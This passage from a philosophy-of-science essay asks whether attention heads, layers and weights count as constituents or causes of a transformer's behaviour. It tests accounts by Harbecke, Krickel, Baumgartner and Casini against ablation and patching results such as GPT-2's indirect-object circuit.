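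Limiting the phenomenon to what happens at (2,4) solves this, because I then fills it completely. But P is then a cause, and if the completion has no alternative route, the phenomenon is identical to I's activity by Harbecke's test. Citing I's activity then explains little, since it amounts to saying that the induction head copies B because it copies B.

A better repair is to apply part (b) to the whole mechanism instead of to each minimally sufficient condition. P and I would each have to pass the regularity clauses in its own slice, and their cells would have to fill the phenomenon jointly. This fits Harbecke's prose, which compares the phenomenon with its "complete mechanism". He could treat the complete mechanism and a minimally sufficient condition as the same thing when he first wrote the definition. They differ once he tests each stage separately, but the formal clause still equates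 them. The repair gives the right verdict on the two trimmed cells, but on all eight cells the idle ones remain unfilled.

The alternative is to drop part (b), as Baumgartner and Casini do, and require only that constituents lie inside the phenomenon. P and I then meet the condition on the eight-cell boundary without any trimming. Harbecke would lose his test for identity, but Baumgartner and Casini don't need one because they rule out such identities from the start.

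Their full theory would not count P as a constituent, though. They require a set of constituents, none of them redundant, such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set. If the phenomenon is the prediction of B, removing P also changes I, as does anything else that prevents the prediction. The set containing only I is therefore enough, and P is again redundant. Counting both heads as constituents requires combining Baumgartner and Casini's parthood requirement with Harbecke's slices.

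That combination seems to have the least serious drawbacks for a forward pass, provided the researcher fixes the boundary from the model's layers and positions before running the experiments. But it weakens the protection against redrawn boundaries. With separate tests for each stage and no requirement to fill the region, the short-circuit counts as a constituent of the house fire if someone extends the fire's boundary back by an hour. Excluding the short-circuit then requires showing that the extra hour was never part of the fire.

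## Earlier layers that are inside the phenomenon and cause later activity

The previous-token head P can count as a constituent of the completion even though it also causes what the induction head I does in the next layer. Whole layers raise the same problem in a stronger form. Write Rₖ for the residual streams at all token positions after layer k, taken together, and fₖ₊₁ for the function that the next layer computes with its weights. Then

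Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ + fₖ₊₁(Rₖ).

The same step repeats until the last layer, and the final scores depend only on the result. Once the model has computed R₁, the rest of the pass can go only one way, provided the hardware keeps working. In the example with the tokens A B C A, R₁ consists of four vectors, and together they determine where I attends, what it copies and which token scores highest. (When a model writes one token at a time, the later layers also need the stored keys and values.)

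The state after the first layer is therefore sufficient for the second layer's work, which it causes. It is also sufficient for the completion. If the phenomenon is the whole pass, this state lies inside it, so the first layer is a candidate constituent by location. But it is not obvious what this adds, since we could already say that the first layer caused everything that came after it.

### What a part can cause

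Lewis requires that a cause and its effect not overlap, but this rules out less than one might expect. Let W be the whole pass, U the computation in the layers up to some point, and V the rest of the pass.

1. U is part of W, so the two overlap, and neither can cause the other.
2. U is not all of W, so W has parts that do not overlap U. Their fusion is the remainder, V.
3. U and V have no part in common, so the ban on overlap allows U to cause V.
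4. A change in the state that U leaves behind changes V, as the equation describes. By most theories of causation, U therefore does cause V.

A part cannot cause the whole that contains it, but it can cause the rest of that whole. When people say the first domino made the whole row fall, they presumably mean it made the other dominoes fall.

Craver and colleagues make a similar argument about the action potential, but their reason is that the rising phase would otherwise have to cause itself. This assumes that causing a whole means causing each of its parts, which seems too strict. A builder who finishes a half-built house causes there to be a house without causing its foundations. Step 1 relies only on overlap, so it doesn't need this assumption.

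Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, doubts that step 1 applies to mechanisms. The atoms of a molecule could exist without any bonds between them, in which case the fusion of the atoms would exist but the molecule would not. He concludes that atoms are not parts of molecules in the sense that Lewis's restriction requires, so the restriction does not stop the parts of a mechanism from causing it. But the example shows only that a molecule is more than the fusion of its atoms. A molecule may still overlap each of its atoms, and the restriction requires only overlap. The doubt also does not apply to Harbecke's regions or to sets of operations in a graph, which are parts of one another in Lewis's sense.

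If the first layer had worked differently, the whole pass would have been different too, partly because the pass contains that layer's work and partly because later layers would have responded differently. Containment alone changes the pass in the way that repainting a door changes how a house looks. It applies to every operation in the pass, including those of head D, whose output no later operation uses. P differs from D because later layers respond to P, which is ordinary causation.

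The residual stream can suggest a further kind of dependence, because the final vector is a sum that includes the first layer's output. Suppose that the starting vector contributes 1 to the score for B, the first layer adds 2, and the second layer adds 6, twice the total it reads. The score is 9. Without the first layer's output, the second layer would read 1 and add 2, for a score of 3. Of the 6 points lost, 2 are the first layer's own term and 4 come from the second layer's weaker response. All 6 are a causal effect of removing the first layer's output, though the 2 points may look like a constitutive contribution. The first layer's activity is part of the pass but not part of the score, which is a later result. The hardware reaches the score by carrying the first layer's output forward and adding to it, and a fault could interrupt that step like any other.

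### Cutting the phenomenon into stages

Harbecke expects the constituents on one level to cause one another. He counts a set of factors as a mechanism only if they belong to the same level and causal paths connect them all. In one of his diagrams, seven factors constitute a phenomenon, and a causal chain runs from the second through the fourth to the seventh. A complete model lists all seven and the causal links between them. Early and late layers fit this pattern.

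He also discusses an objection that turns the remainder argument against his theory. A phenomenon such as a rat's learning takes time, so if an experimenter stops one constituent, the phenomenon can change only afterwards. The experiment then shows that the constituent causes a later stage of the phenomenon. Existing methods for finding causes can already establish that, so a separate method for finding constituents would be unnecessary.

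Harbecke replies by appealing to proportionality, the idea that a cause should be about as specific as its effect requires. If a thermostat is set to switch the heating off at 20 degrees and the room is at 20.4, the heating is off because the room reached 20 degrees, not because it is at exactly 20.4. He argues that constituents are often too fine-grained to count as causes of a phenomenon's output or of its stages. The opening of particular receptors, for example, may be too specific to be the cause of a rat's left turn, even if the rat would not have turned without it. He adds that many cognitive phenomena have no identifiable stages. Psychologists detect a person's tendency to conform to a group only through behaviour, and they cannot identify the first half of that tendency inside the person's head.

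These replies are much weaker for a transformer. Its stages are easy to identify because they are the layers. P's activity is no more fine-grained than I's, so proportionality gives no reason to deny that one causes the other. It does give a reason to deny that the complete state R₁ causes the completion. Removing D would change R₁ but not the completion, so R₁ contains far more detail than the effect requires. But the fact that position 2 carries the mark "after A" is not too detailed. Proportionality therefore requires a better description of the cause, and the objection still applies under that description.

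Suppose researchers know all the causal connections within a mechanism, and also know that varying each element changes the behaviour by which they detect the phenomenon. Harbecke also grants that they can then infer that every element that has occurred in the phenomenon's region at least once is a constituent. They would generally learn nothing from further tests for constitution. He considers this harmless because scientists virtually never know so much. But this matters more for transformers than for brains, because researchers can know this much about a two-layer model. They would then be identifying its constituents by causation and location alone.

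### Temporal parts of the phenomenon

Krickel builds the stages into the definition of constitution itself, partly to avoid experiments that would have to change a part and the whole at once. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel starts from acting entities, which are objects doing something over a period, such as a mouse finding its way through a water maze. An acting entity has two kinds of parts, which are themselves acting entities:

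- A temporal part involves the same object, and its activity takes place during the larger activity but starts later or ends earlier. One example is the mouse turning left.
- A spatial part involves an object that occupies a smaller region inside the larger one, and its activity takes place during the larger activity. One example is the hippocampus generating a map while the mouse swims.

A spatial part and a temporal part of the same phenomenon can occupy separate regions, so one can cause the other. The mouse turns left, which changes the activity of its hippocampus a moment later, which then affects when the mouse finds the platform. Krickel generalises this pattern. The activity of a part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon, which is her term for being a constituent, if and only if:

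- (i) the activity is a spatial part of the phenomenon,
- (ii) some temporal part of the phenomenon causes it, and
- (iii) it causes some temporal part of the phenomenon.

A normal mouse's stomach is inside the mouse but fails (ii) and (iii). Krickel imagines an exception, a mouse with a weak stomach that growls whenever the mouse moves quickly. The growling disturbs the mouse's movements, and in this case it is a constituent. Her definition concerns particular events, and researchers must compare many similar animals to reach a general claim.

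Suppose the phenomenon in the transformer runs from reading the tokens to the final scores, and each of its temporal parts is the model's computation on all positions at one stage. Reading the tokens causes P's activity, which changes the second layer's computation. The first layer's computation causes I's activity, which changes the final scores. Both heads therefore satisfy the definition. Unlike Harbecke's account, Krickel's does not need separate tests for P and I, or anything to fill the cells that cannot affect the prediction.

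Krickel has a harder time excluding D. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream would still carry D's output forward at position 3, so the model's state after the second layer would differ without D. If every later stage of the pass counts as a temporal part of the phenomenon, D satisfies (iii). Krickel could reply that only stages of the completion count, just as the mouse's swimming is part of its navigation and its digestion is not. But although anyone can see a mouse turn, recognising a stage of the completion before the final scores requires first working out the mechanism. If the final scores are the only later stage available, (iii) simply requires a part to cause them.

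Krickel also considers the objection that her definition seems to exclude parts active at the beginning or end of a phenomenon. The earliest activity seems to fail (ii) because no stage precedes it, and the latest seems to fail (iii) because no stage follows it. She answers that we can divide the first or last stage more finely until some part of it comes before or after the activity. This may work for a continuous process in a brain, but a computational graph has finitely many operations. We can divide the conversion of the final vector into scores into multiplications and additions, but nothing inside the phenomenon follows the last addition. By Krickel's definition, that addition is not a constituent of the pass, although the pass could not produce its scores without it.

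Krickel insists that constitutive relevance is not a causal relation, since a constituent overlaps the phenomenon, but her definition uses only parthood and causation. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that theories modelled so closely on causation, including hers and Harbecke's, do not yield a distinctly non-causal relation. Condition (i) does not mention causes, but it requires only containment.

### Whatever lies between the input and the output

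Some philosophers accept that constitutive relevance is causal. Krickel reports that Bert Leuridan treats it as a special kind of causal relevance. Totte Harinen reaches a similar view by dividing the phenomenon into its input and its output. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, explains that this removes an ambiguity about what it means to change a phenomenon. Putting a rat at the start of a maze starts the process but does not ensure that the rat finishes. On Harinen's account, a researcher changes the input to see whether a component responds, and changes the component to see whether the output responds. The component overlaps neither the input nor the output, so these causal claims satisfy Lewis's restriction. In the transformer, the input is the prompt, the component is P and the output is the score for B.

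Craver and colleagues' account has the same structure, and they call a constituent's place in it causal betweenness. They still deny that parts cause the whole. In their view, the causal process makes claims about constitution true. An early layer then presents no difficulty, because it counts as a constituent by being affected by the prompt and affecting the prediction.

Because this view gives up spatial parthood, it can count events outside the model as constituents of the model's writing, as the earlier search engine example shows. Suppose the phenomenon is the model writing its answer about the lake, with the user's question as input and the finished answer as output. The search engine's lookup lies causally between the two, so on this view it is a constituent of the model's writing even though it ran on another machine. A researcher who wanted to study the model alone could choose a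 later input, such as the arrival of the search results, but that would also leave out the passes in which the model wrote the query.

Baumgartner and Casini point out that "causally between" could also mean different things. It could require only a path in the causal diagram, or it could require that influence can pass along the whole path. In their example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and hair grows if testosterone falls below a threshold, but the drug cannot lower it that far. A path then leads from the drug through testosterone to hair growth, but taking the drug has no effect on hair growth.

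For a transformer, requiring only a path to the final score is too weak. The architecture allows I to read position 3, so even D has such a path, as do most operations in the earlier layers. Requiring influence to pass along that path excludes D. It also excludes a head that responds to the prompt if no prompt could make it respond nearly strongly enough to change the score.

Kistler objects that causal betweenness makes mechanisms disappear. A neuron's firing has an input and an output, so the same analysis replaces it with a chain of molecular events, and each of those with a chain of smaller events. The result is one long chain of the smallest events, and words such as "neuron" only label stretches of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and replies to it that there may be no smallest events and that fundamental physics may have no place for causation. He also argues that scientists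 manipulate and measure whole worms, not just their smallest parts, which is a strong reason to think whole worms are real.

Nihilism about attention heads is less strange than nihilism about worms. The work a head does consists of multiplications and additions, and experimenters remove a head by overwriting some of the resulting numbers. But even if "head" is only a label for a stretch of arithmetic, some labels are better than others. "Previous-token head" refers to arithmetic that does the same job on many different texts, whereas a random selection of multiplications would not.

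Kistler's alternative again uses location, together with timing, to decide which causal findings are also constitutive. Researchers first build a separate causal model for each component, using interventions and measurements suited to its level. They then count the component as a constituent if it is spatially inside the system, acts after the input and before the output, and is a causal intermediary between them.

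### Whether constitution explains anything further

Weinberger argues that on accounts such as Harinen's, constitution provides no distinct kind of explanation. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and someone names the whole chain C. Y is part of C, and neither causes the other, so their relation is non-causal. Weinberger's objection is that part-whole relations are this easy to come by, and naming the chain explains nothing new about it.

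He does think components can explain something, because they are intermediate causes. Knowing what lies between a cause and its effect helps researchers predict whether the cause would still work in other circumstances. In his example, a drug lowers cholesterol but raises blood pressure, and scientists suspect that it works better in people with high blood pressure. They are considering a second drug to keep blood pressure down. To find out whether it would cancel the first drug's benefit, they need to know what the first drug would do to cholesterol if blood pressure stayed where it would have been without that drug. If the first drug would then do nothing, the second would cancel its benefit. Blood pressure matters here because it is an intermediate cause, whether or not anyone calls it a component.

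P is useful in the same way. Someone who knows that P marks each token with its immediate predecessor can predict that the two-layer model, given A X B C A, will continue with X instead of B. This prediction depends on what P causes, and would be just as good even if the phenomenon began at the second layer and P lay outside it.

Weinberger seems to be right about a single head. The completion's dependence on P consists of P's place in the pass and its effects on the rest of the pass. But the pass's operations, taken together, do not cause the pass, because once all of them have occurred, the pass has occurred too. A researcher who knows a behaviour only from the outside still learns something by finding out which operations it consists of.

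Weinberger would answer that this redescribes causal relations within one level, and that a redescription is not a new kind of explanation even if it took years to discover. The disagreement may be partly about the word "explanation". Either way, the inclusion condition helps decide which causes belong in an account of the chosen phenomenon. A researcher who defines the phenomenon as the whole pass will include the first layer in a description of how the pass unfolds and leave out the training run that produced the model.

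### Necessity and arithmetic

Couch requires that a mechanism metaphysically guarantee its capacity, and this might still distinguish constitution from causation. An early layer would then be less strongly tied to the later layers than the complete mechanism is to the forward pass.

In a transformer, however, the second layer's numbers follow from R₁ and the weights by arithmetic, which would be the same under different laws of nature. If this is the relevant kind of certainty, Couch's standard would class the first layer's effect on the second as constitution. The remainder argument would also face a problem, because Lewis requires that a cause and its effect neither overlap nor imply each other.

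Both problems come from confusing numbers with the events in which hardware computes them. 2 + 2 necessarily equals 4, but a calculator that shows "2 + 2" may not go on to show "4", because its battery may fail. Similarly, a server can compute R₁ and lose power before it computes R₂. Computing R₁ therefore does not imply computing R₂, and the connection between these events depends on the laws of physics and on working equipment. This connection is causal by Couch's standard, and Lewis's restriction permits it.

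Someone who locates the parts in a computational graph might object that a power cut cannot interrupt a graph. We could define a run as a complete and correct execution of the network, so that any run containing R₁ must also contain the R₂ that follows from it. But R₂ is then guaranteed by the assumption that the whole run took place, not by the first layer's work.

The full set of operations guarantees the pass, since no power cut can prevent a pass that has already happened. So Couch's standard gives a sensible result for the complete mechanism. It is less helpful for P, which guarantees neither I's activity nor the completion. Couch could count P only as a nonredundant member of a set that guarantees the completion, but P is redundant, and the stronger necessity doesn't change that.

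### Weights as standing conditions

The prompt sets off the activity of P and I but does not change the weights. Training fixed them in advance, and every layer uses them. The model would not complete the phrase without suitable weights, so it matters whether they count as constituents too.

The bicycle's bottom bracket is the same kind of case, since pedalling does not change it. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism they know of depends on such stable structures. In the roundworm, for example, an action potential does not change the structure of the neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

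Baumgartner and Casini compare such structures to the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match needs oxygen to start a fire but does not cause the oxygen to be there, so the oxygen affects the fire without lying on the causal path from the match to the fire. The bracket likewise affects the bicycle's movement without lying on the causal path from the pedalling to the movement. Craver and colleagues could admit every such standing condition, including gravity. They could instead admit only those that are parts of the bicycle, but that would bring back the acting object that they removed from their account.

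The weights are a standing condition of a forward pass, as oxygen is of a fire. What an attention head does depends on the residual stream, which changes with the prompt, and on the weights, which do not. If we count every standing condition as a constituent, we include the weights, but also the power supply and the cooling system. If we count none, we exclude the weights, even though Muşat and colleagues could work out a small model's mechanism from them.

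Parthood separates the weights from the power supply, as most people would expect, but only if we choose the right kind of part. The region of a chip that stores weights also contains electric current and warm silicon, so counting everything in that region as a part includes too much. A computational graph works better because it can show the weights as inputs to operations and leaves out the power supply. But it shows the weights only if whoever draws it chooses to include them. The expression fₖ₊₁(Rₖ) leaves them implicit in the function. Writing fₖ₊₁(Rₖ, θₖ₊₁) instead, where θₖ₊₁ is that layer's weights, makes them a separate item that can be inside or outside the phenomenon.

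The table applies the accounts to a whole pass of the two-layer model, assuming that the prompt has no effect on the power supply.

| Account | Head P | Weights | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krickel | constituent | not a constituent | not a constituent |
| Causal betweenness, with influence passing through | constituent | not a constituent | not a constituent |
| Causal betweenness plus all standing conditions | constituent | constituent | constituent |
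| Causal betweenness plus standing conditions that are parts of the model | constituent | constituent | not a constituent |
| Baumgartner and Casini | not a constituent, because I's activity makes it redundant | not a constituent | not a constituent |

Krickel's condition (ii) excludes the weights because no stage of the pass causes them. Baumgartner and Casini exclude the bracket because it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement. The weights are excluded for a similar reason, since a different prompt can change the prediction without changing the weights. Craver has changed his position. In 2007 he treated a beating heart as a mere background condition for completing a word from its first letters, because changing the task would not change the heartbeat.

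Kistler considers it an unjustified prejudice to think that only changes can be causes. He proposes that stable states, as well as activities, can be constituents, and says that the same experiments would identify them. But his criterion requires each constituent's activity to be an effect of the system's input, and a prompt does not cause a model's weights. To count the weights as constituents, he would also have to relax that requirement.

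We get a more useful answer from Mackie's idea of a causal field, the background against which we compare cases. The weights don't vary among runs of one trained model, so they belong to the background, and comparing those runs can't show that they are nonredundant. The weights do vary among runs of the same model at different points in training, and the completion varies with them. An explanation of why a model completes one prompt and fails on another can therefore omit the weights, but an explanation of why it succeeds only after training must include them.

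Even in the second case, the weights may not need to be listed as a separate constituent. P's weights make it a previous-token head, much as a receptor's molecular structure makes it respond to one neurotransmitter and not another. If P's activity is already listed, the weights are included as the structure of the thing that is active. Krickel can say this because her constituents are objects doing something, but Harbecke can't put it in these terms because he replaces objects and their activities with regions of space-time.

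## What ablation and patching can add to the verdict

To sort a network's components into causes and constituents, researchers first need to know which components matter, which they learn by intervening on them. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution during a forward pass and run the later layers without it. In activation patching, they replace the component's activation with the value it took on another prompt. In the heron passage, for example, an experimenter could set a first-layer head's output to zero, or replace it with the same head's output for a passage about grey geese.

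Both experiments measure a difference. Let m be the model's score for the right word minus its score for a rival, a the component's normal activation, and a′ the replacement. The effect is

Δ = m(a) − m(a′).

The formula has no term for the phenomenon's boundary, so researchers who place the start of the phenomenon at different layers still measure the same Δ. They can agree that a first-layer head is relevant but disagree about whether it is a constituent or a cause.

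Knowing that a component is causally relevant also doesn't establish what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because several accounts of a component's role can predict the same drop after ablation. They recommend stating the role in advance and deriving predictions about which later quantities should change and which should not. Such experiments can reveal a great deal about a head, but they don't locate the boundary of the phenomenon.

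### Choosing the replacement

The size of Δ depends on which values replace the original activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve feed-forward neurons from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and tested them on ten questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they took on other capital questions barely changed the margin. Their activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53.

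The two results differ because they rest on different comparisons. The neurons' activations are nearly constant across runs on capital questions, so the neurons belong to the background there, as the weights do across runs of one trained model. But the neurons make a clear difference when those runs are compared with runs in which they are silent. Whether they count as nonredundant therefore depends on the range of cases compared, and the choice of replacement activation sets that range.

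The result of patching also depends on its direction. An experimenter can put a value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run (noising) or a value from a normal prompt into a corrupted run (denoising). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when a circuit's components work in series and all are needed, noising finds every component but denoising finds only the last. The toy network showed the same pattern. Removing the previous-token head stopped the completion, but restoring the induction head's activity alone brought it back. A researcher who only denoises may therefore miss the early heads, wherever the boundary lies.

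### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model was found in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits.

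The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. The table counts layers from 0, as Wang and colleagues do.

| Class | Heads | Layers | Acts at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | token after the first "John" | records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | signals that the name has occurred already |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | gives the same signal by another route |
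| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | last token | steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | last token | copies "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | last token | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | last token | helps supply the answer if the name movers are missing |

The total is 26 only if it includes one duplicate-token head and two induction heads that the paper calls "fuzzy" because they spread their attention more widely. Wang and colleagues also describe the circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The model has 144 heads, so a sixteen-token prompt has 2,304 such pairs, and 26 is 1.1% of that. The circuit's share of the heads alone is much larger, at 18%.

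Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the final scores. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and sent it only along direct routes to a chosen later component, holding all other heads at their normal values. They first found the heads that act on the scores, then the heads that act on those, and so on back to layer 0.

Wang and colleagues did not trace every route. The name movers also read from the position of "Mary", but they assumed that little task-specific work had happened there, because the name comes early in the sentence. They also chose not to intervene on the embeddings or the feed-forward units, because they wanted to understand the attention heads. The model still performed well after the removal of any single feed-forward unit except the first, but it could not do the task when all the units after the first layer were removed.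 The 26 heads are therefore not a complete mechanism in Harbecke's sense.

If the phenomenon is the whole forward pass, all 26 heads lie inside it. If it starts at layer 7, the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads lie outside it and count as causes rather than parts of it, even though the measured effects are the same.

Patching did reveal something about role. The induction heads here do not raise the score of the token they find, as they do in the toy network. They help tell the S-inhibition heads where the first "John" stood. To separate this position signal from information about the name itself, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences that gave the wrong position, the wrong name or both. Let p be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. Let t be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and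 −1 if it is inverted. The margin for "Mary" was then roughly

2.31p + 0.99t.

With only the position inverted, the formula predicts −1.32, and the measured margin was −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation over the sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's margin. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close for randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, almost the whole original margin. The full model evidently had resources that the circuit did not include.

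### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now contributed more to the right answer, and one of the negative name movers switched from lowering the margin to raising it.

Couch's treatment of the kidneys gives a better verdict on the name movers than the 5% alone, which might suggest that they hardly matter. The name movers did the work on the ordinary run, so they are relevant to it, even though other heads could have taken over. By the same standard, most of the backup heads' work belongs to a different occasion, the run without name movers. Harbecke can put the backup route on his list of alternatives. Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys as constituents because each belongs to some minimal set, though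 perhaps not the same one. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads therefore include both the heads the model normally uses and those it can fall back on.

"Compensate" is also too simple a word for what some of these heads do. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third. Removing the name movers did not change the inputs to these two heads, so they could not have responded to the removal. If their effect on the scores grew, it was because later parts of the network processed their output differently.

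Brains complicate ablation in a similar way. In Hu and colleagues' example, silencing a song region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. The observed change reflects both the loss of the part and how the rest of the system responds. In a network, the experimenter can separate the two by running the ablation once with the other heads free to respond and once with them frozen. The first run measures what the model loses overall, and the second measures what the removed heads contributed directly.

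### Several circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. According to Yavuz, the behaviour of small networks trained on toy tasks generally had no unique explanation, because several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and one circuit allowed several interpretations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They looked for sets of connections that could do the task with every other connection zeroed. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first set had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, and the model chose the right name every time with either one. The sets shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct connections in the two combined.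 Chen and colleagues also found a set of just three connections, and they could still find another good set after removing any one of the three.

Their graph runs from the input to the output and includes feed-forward units as well as heads, so they counted upstream components that Wang and colleagues had left in the background. But the graph does not distinguish token positions. A head's work at "Mary" and at the last token belongs to the same node, so the graph cannot represent a boundary drawn by position. Low overlap in connections also does not imply low overlap in heads. With only 144 heads and twelve feed-forward units available, two sets of more than a thousand connections may well use many of the same components.

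If both sets were complete mechanisms of the same occurrence, they would pose a problem for Harbecke's definition, which would require them to fill the same region. They do not if connections count as parts. But the results do not clearly show two mechanisms at work in an ordinary run. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and left everything else running, the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The removal took out only the 96 connections that the sets share, leaving 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 in place. Either the shared connections are crucial or the rest of the network interferes with the second set. The second set is sufficient when all else is zero, but the model does not normally run under that condition.

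Chen and colleagues disagree with this cautious reading. They contrast their circuits with backup heads, which become active after damage, and treat having several circuits as a feature of normal operation. They argue on theoretical grounds that the number of possible subgraphs grows so fast with a model's size that several sparse ones are likely to fit. That is a good reason to expect many searches to succeed, but it doesn't establish that each result describes a separate process in the unablated model.

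### Neurons that can each change the answer

Yavuz began from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire that used an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal units influenced a particular answer. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed eighteen neurons selected from the graph, the model answered "Simba", and its probability for "Scar" was 0.24. Removing eighteen random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The public account omits how Goodfire chose the number eighteen and what it put in the neurons' place.

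Yavuz built similar questions, each leading through an intermediate answer, as this one leads through Simba to Scar. In three small models, he patched twelve neurons at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, with their values from a prompt that asked only for the intermediate answer. The model came to prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, but never did when he patched random neurons instead. All earlier token positions kept their normal values, so what the model had computed at those positions still served as input.

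He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preference.

If patching either of two subsets destroys the preference for "Scar", then that preference depends on something in each of them, so the result doesn't show two separate mechanisms for the right answer. Similarly, a car stops if you cut its fuel line or take off its wheels, because driving needs both. Chen and colleagues' sets, by contrast, are alternatives, since each can produce the right answer alone.

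The results also illustrate the threshold problem. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so overturning a narrow preference takes fewer neurons. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 successful cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast deserves little weight.

Two further studies give reason to doubt that a circuit found over many prompts describes any one of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over examples can make several mechanisms look like one circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits of heads and feed-forward units recur across examples but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks. Circuits of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A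 researcher applying the inclusion clause should therefore check that the circuit holds for the prompt in question.

Chen and colleagues point out that MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, gives better scores to circuits that preserve performance with fewer components. A component that contributes the same amount on every prompt can be left out of such a circuit without hurting performance if the experimenter replaces it with its average, but not if the experimenter replaces it with zero. One circuit may therefore be smaller than another only because it leaves more of these constant contributions in the background.

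### Why an intervention on the whole also changes a part

Craver's two-way test, mutual manipulability, was supposed to let experimenters establish constitution by intervening on both the part and the phenomenon. The interventions must be ideal in the sense of James Woodward's theory of causation, which means that an intervention on one may affect the other only through its effect on the first.

Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* uses the folding of a mimosa leaf as its example. Cells in the plant release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Touching the plant sets off the ion release, which is part of the folding. Although the touch looks like an intervention on the folding as a whole, it does not release the ions by first producing the folding.

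The argument is general:

1. A phenomenon cannot change unless at least one of its constituents changes.
2. Whatever changes the phenomenon therefore also changes a constituent.
3. The phenomenon and the constituent overlap, so neither change causes the other.
4. The intervention must then reach the constituent by a route that does not go through the phenomenon, and so it is not ideal.

Baumgartner and Gebharter call such interventions fat-handed because they change two things at once. The argument applies unchanged to a transformer. Changing the last token of the prompt from A to C stops the toy network's completion by changing what the induction head reads, so the change in the head cannot be a later effect of stopping the completion.

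Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, objects to talking of two routes. When someone pushes a shopping cart full of groceries, there is one push, and it moves the groceries because they are part of what is pushed. He also complains that the critics hold Craver to Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention, although Craver wrote his own. In the discussion below the post, Krickel answers that Craver's version still forbids changing both things directly. She adds that the argument does not depend on the number of routes. It needs only an intervention that changes both things without either change causing the other. Piccinini may be right about the cart, but one push that moves both things gives no evidence about how they are related.

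Baumgartner and Casini argue that if every intervention that changes both levels does so directly, the resulting correlations fit a model in which the part helps constitute the phenomenon just as well as one in which the two merely share causes. So no single experiment can decide between these models, even under ideal conditions.

### A coupling that no intervention breaks

Baumgartner and Casini base their theory, No De-Coupling, on this obstacle. Researchers who have found a set of parts coupled to every known cause of the phenomenon look for another cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any part in the set. If they find one, the set does not constitute the phenomenon. If varied and serious attempts keep failing, constitution is the best explanation, because a model with only shared causes does not explain why the coupling never breaks. The inference remains inductive, since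 someone might still find such a cause. Rejecting a set does not rule out each of its members, because a member may belong to another set that has not been rejected.

The indirect-object circuit fails this test as it stands. An experimenter could change GPT-2 small's answer by overwriting the output of the last feed-forward unit, which runs after all 26 heads. This would not change any of the heads, so the heads alone are not a coupled set. Any set that passes would have to include components that Wang and colleagues did not test.

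The theory also needs its parthood requirement. If a program prints whichever token the model scores highest, anything that changes the model's choice also changes the printed word, yet printing is not a constituent of the forward pass. Baumgartner and Casini can reply that influence reaches the printed word through the choice but reaches a constituent by a separate route. However, they know the route is separate only because the constituent overlaps the phenomenon, and overlap depends on location. A researcher therefore has to draw a boundary before starting the test.

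### Harbecke's reply

Baumgartner and Casini also apply their argument to Harbecke's method, which compares two cases that differ in one factor. If an intervention on that factor can change the phenomenon directly, someone using the method might count an irrelevant part as relevant.

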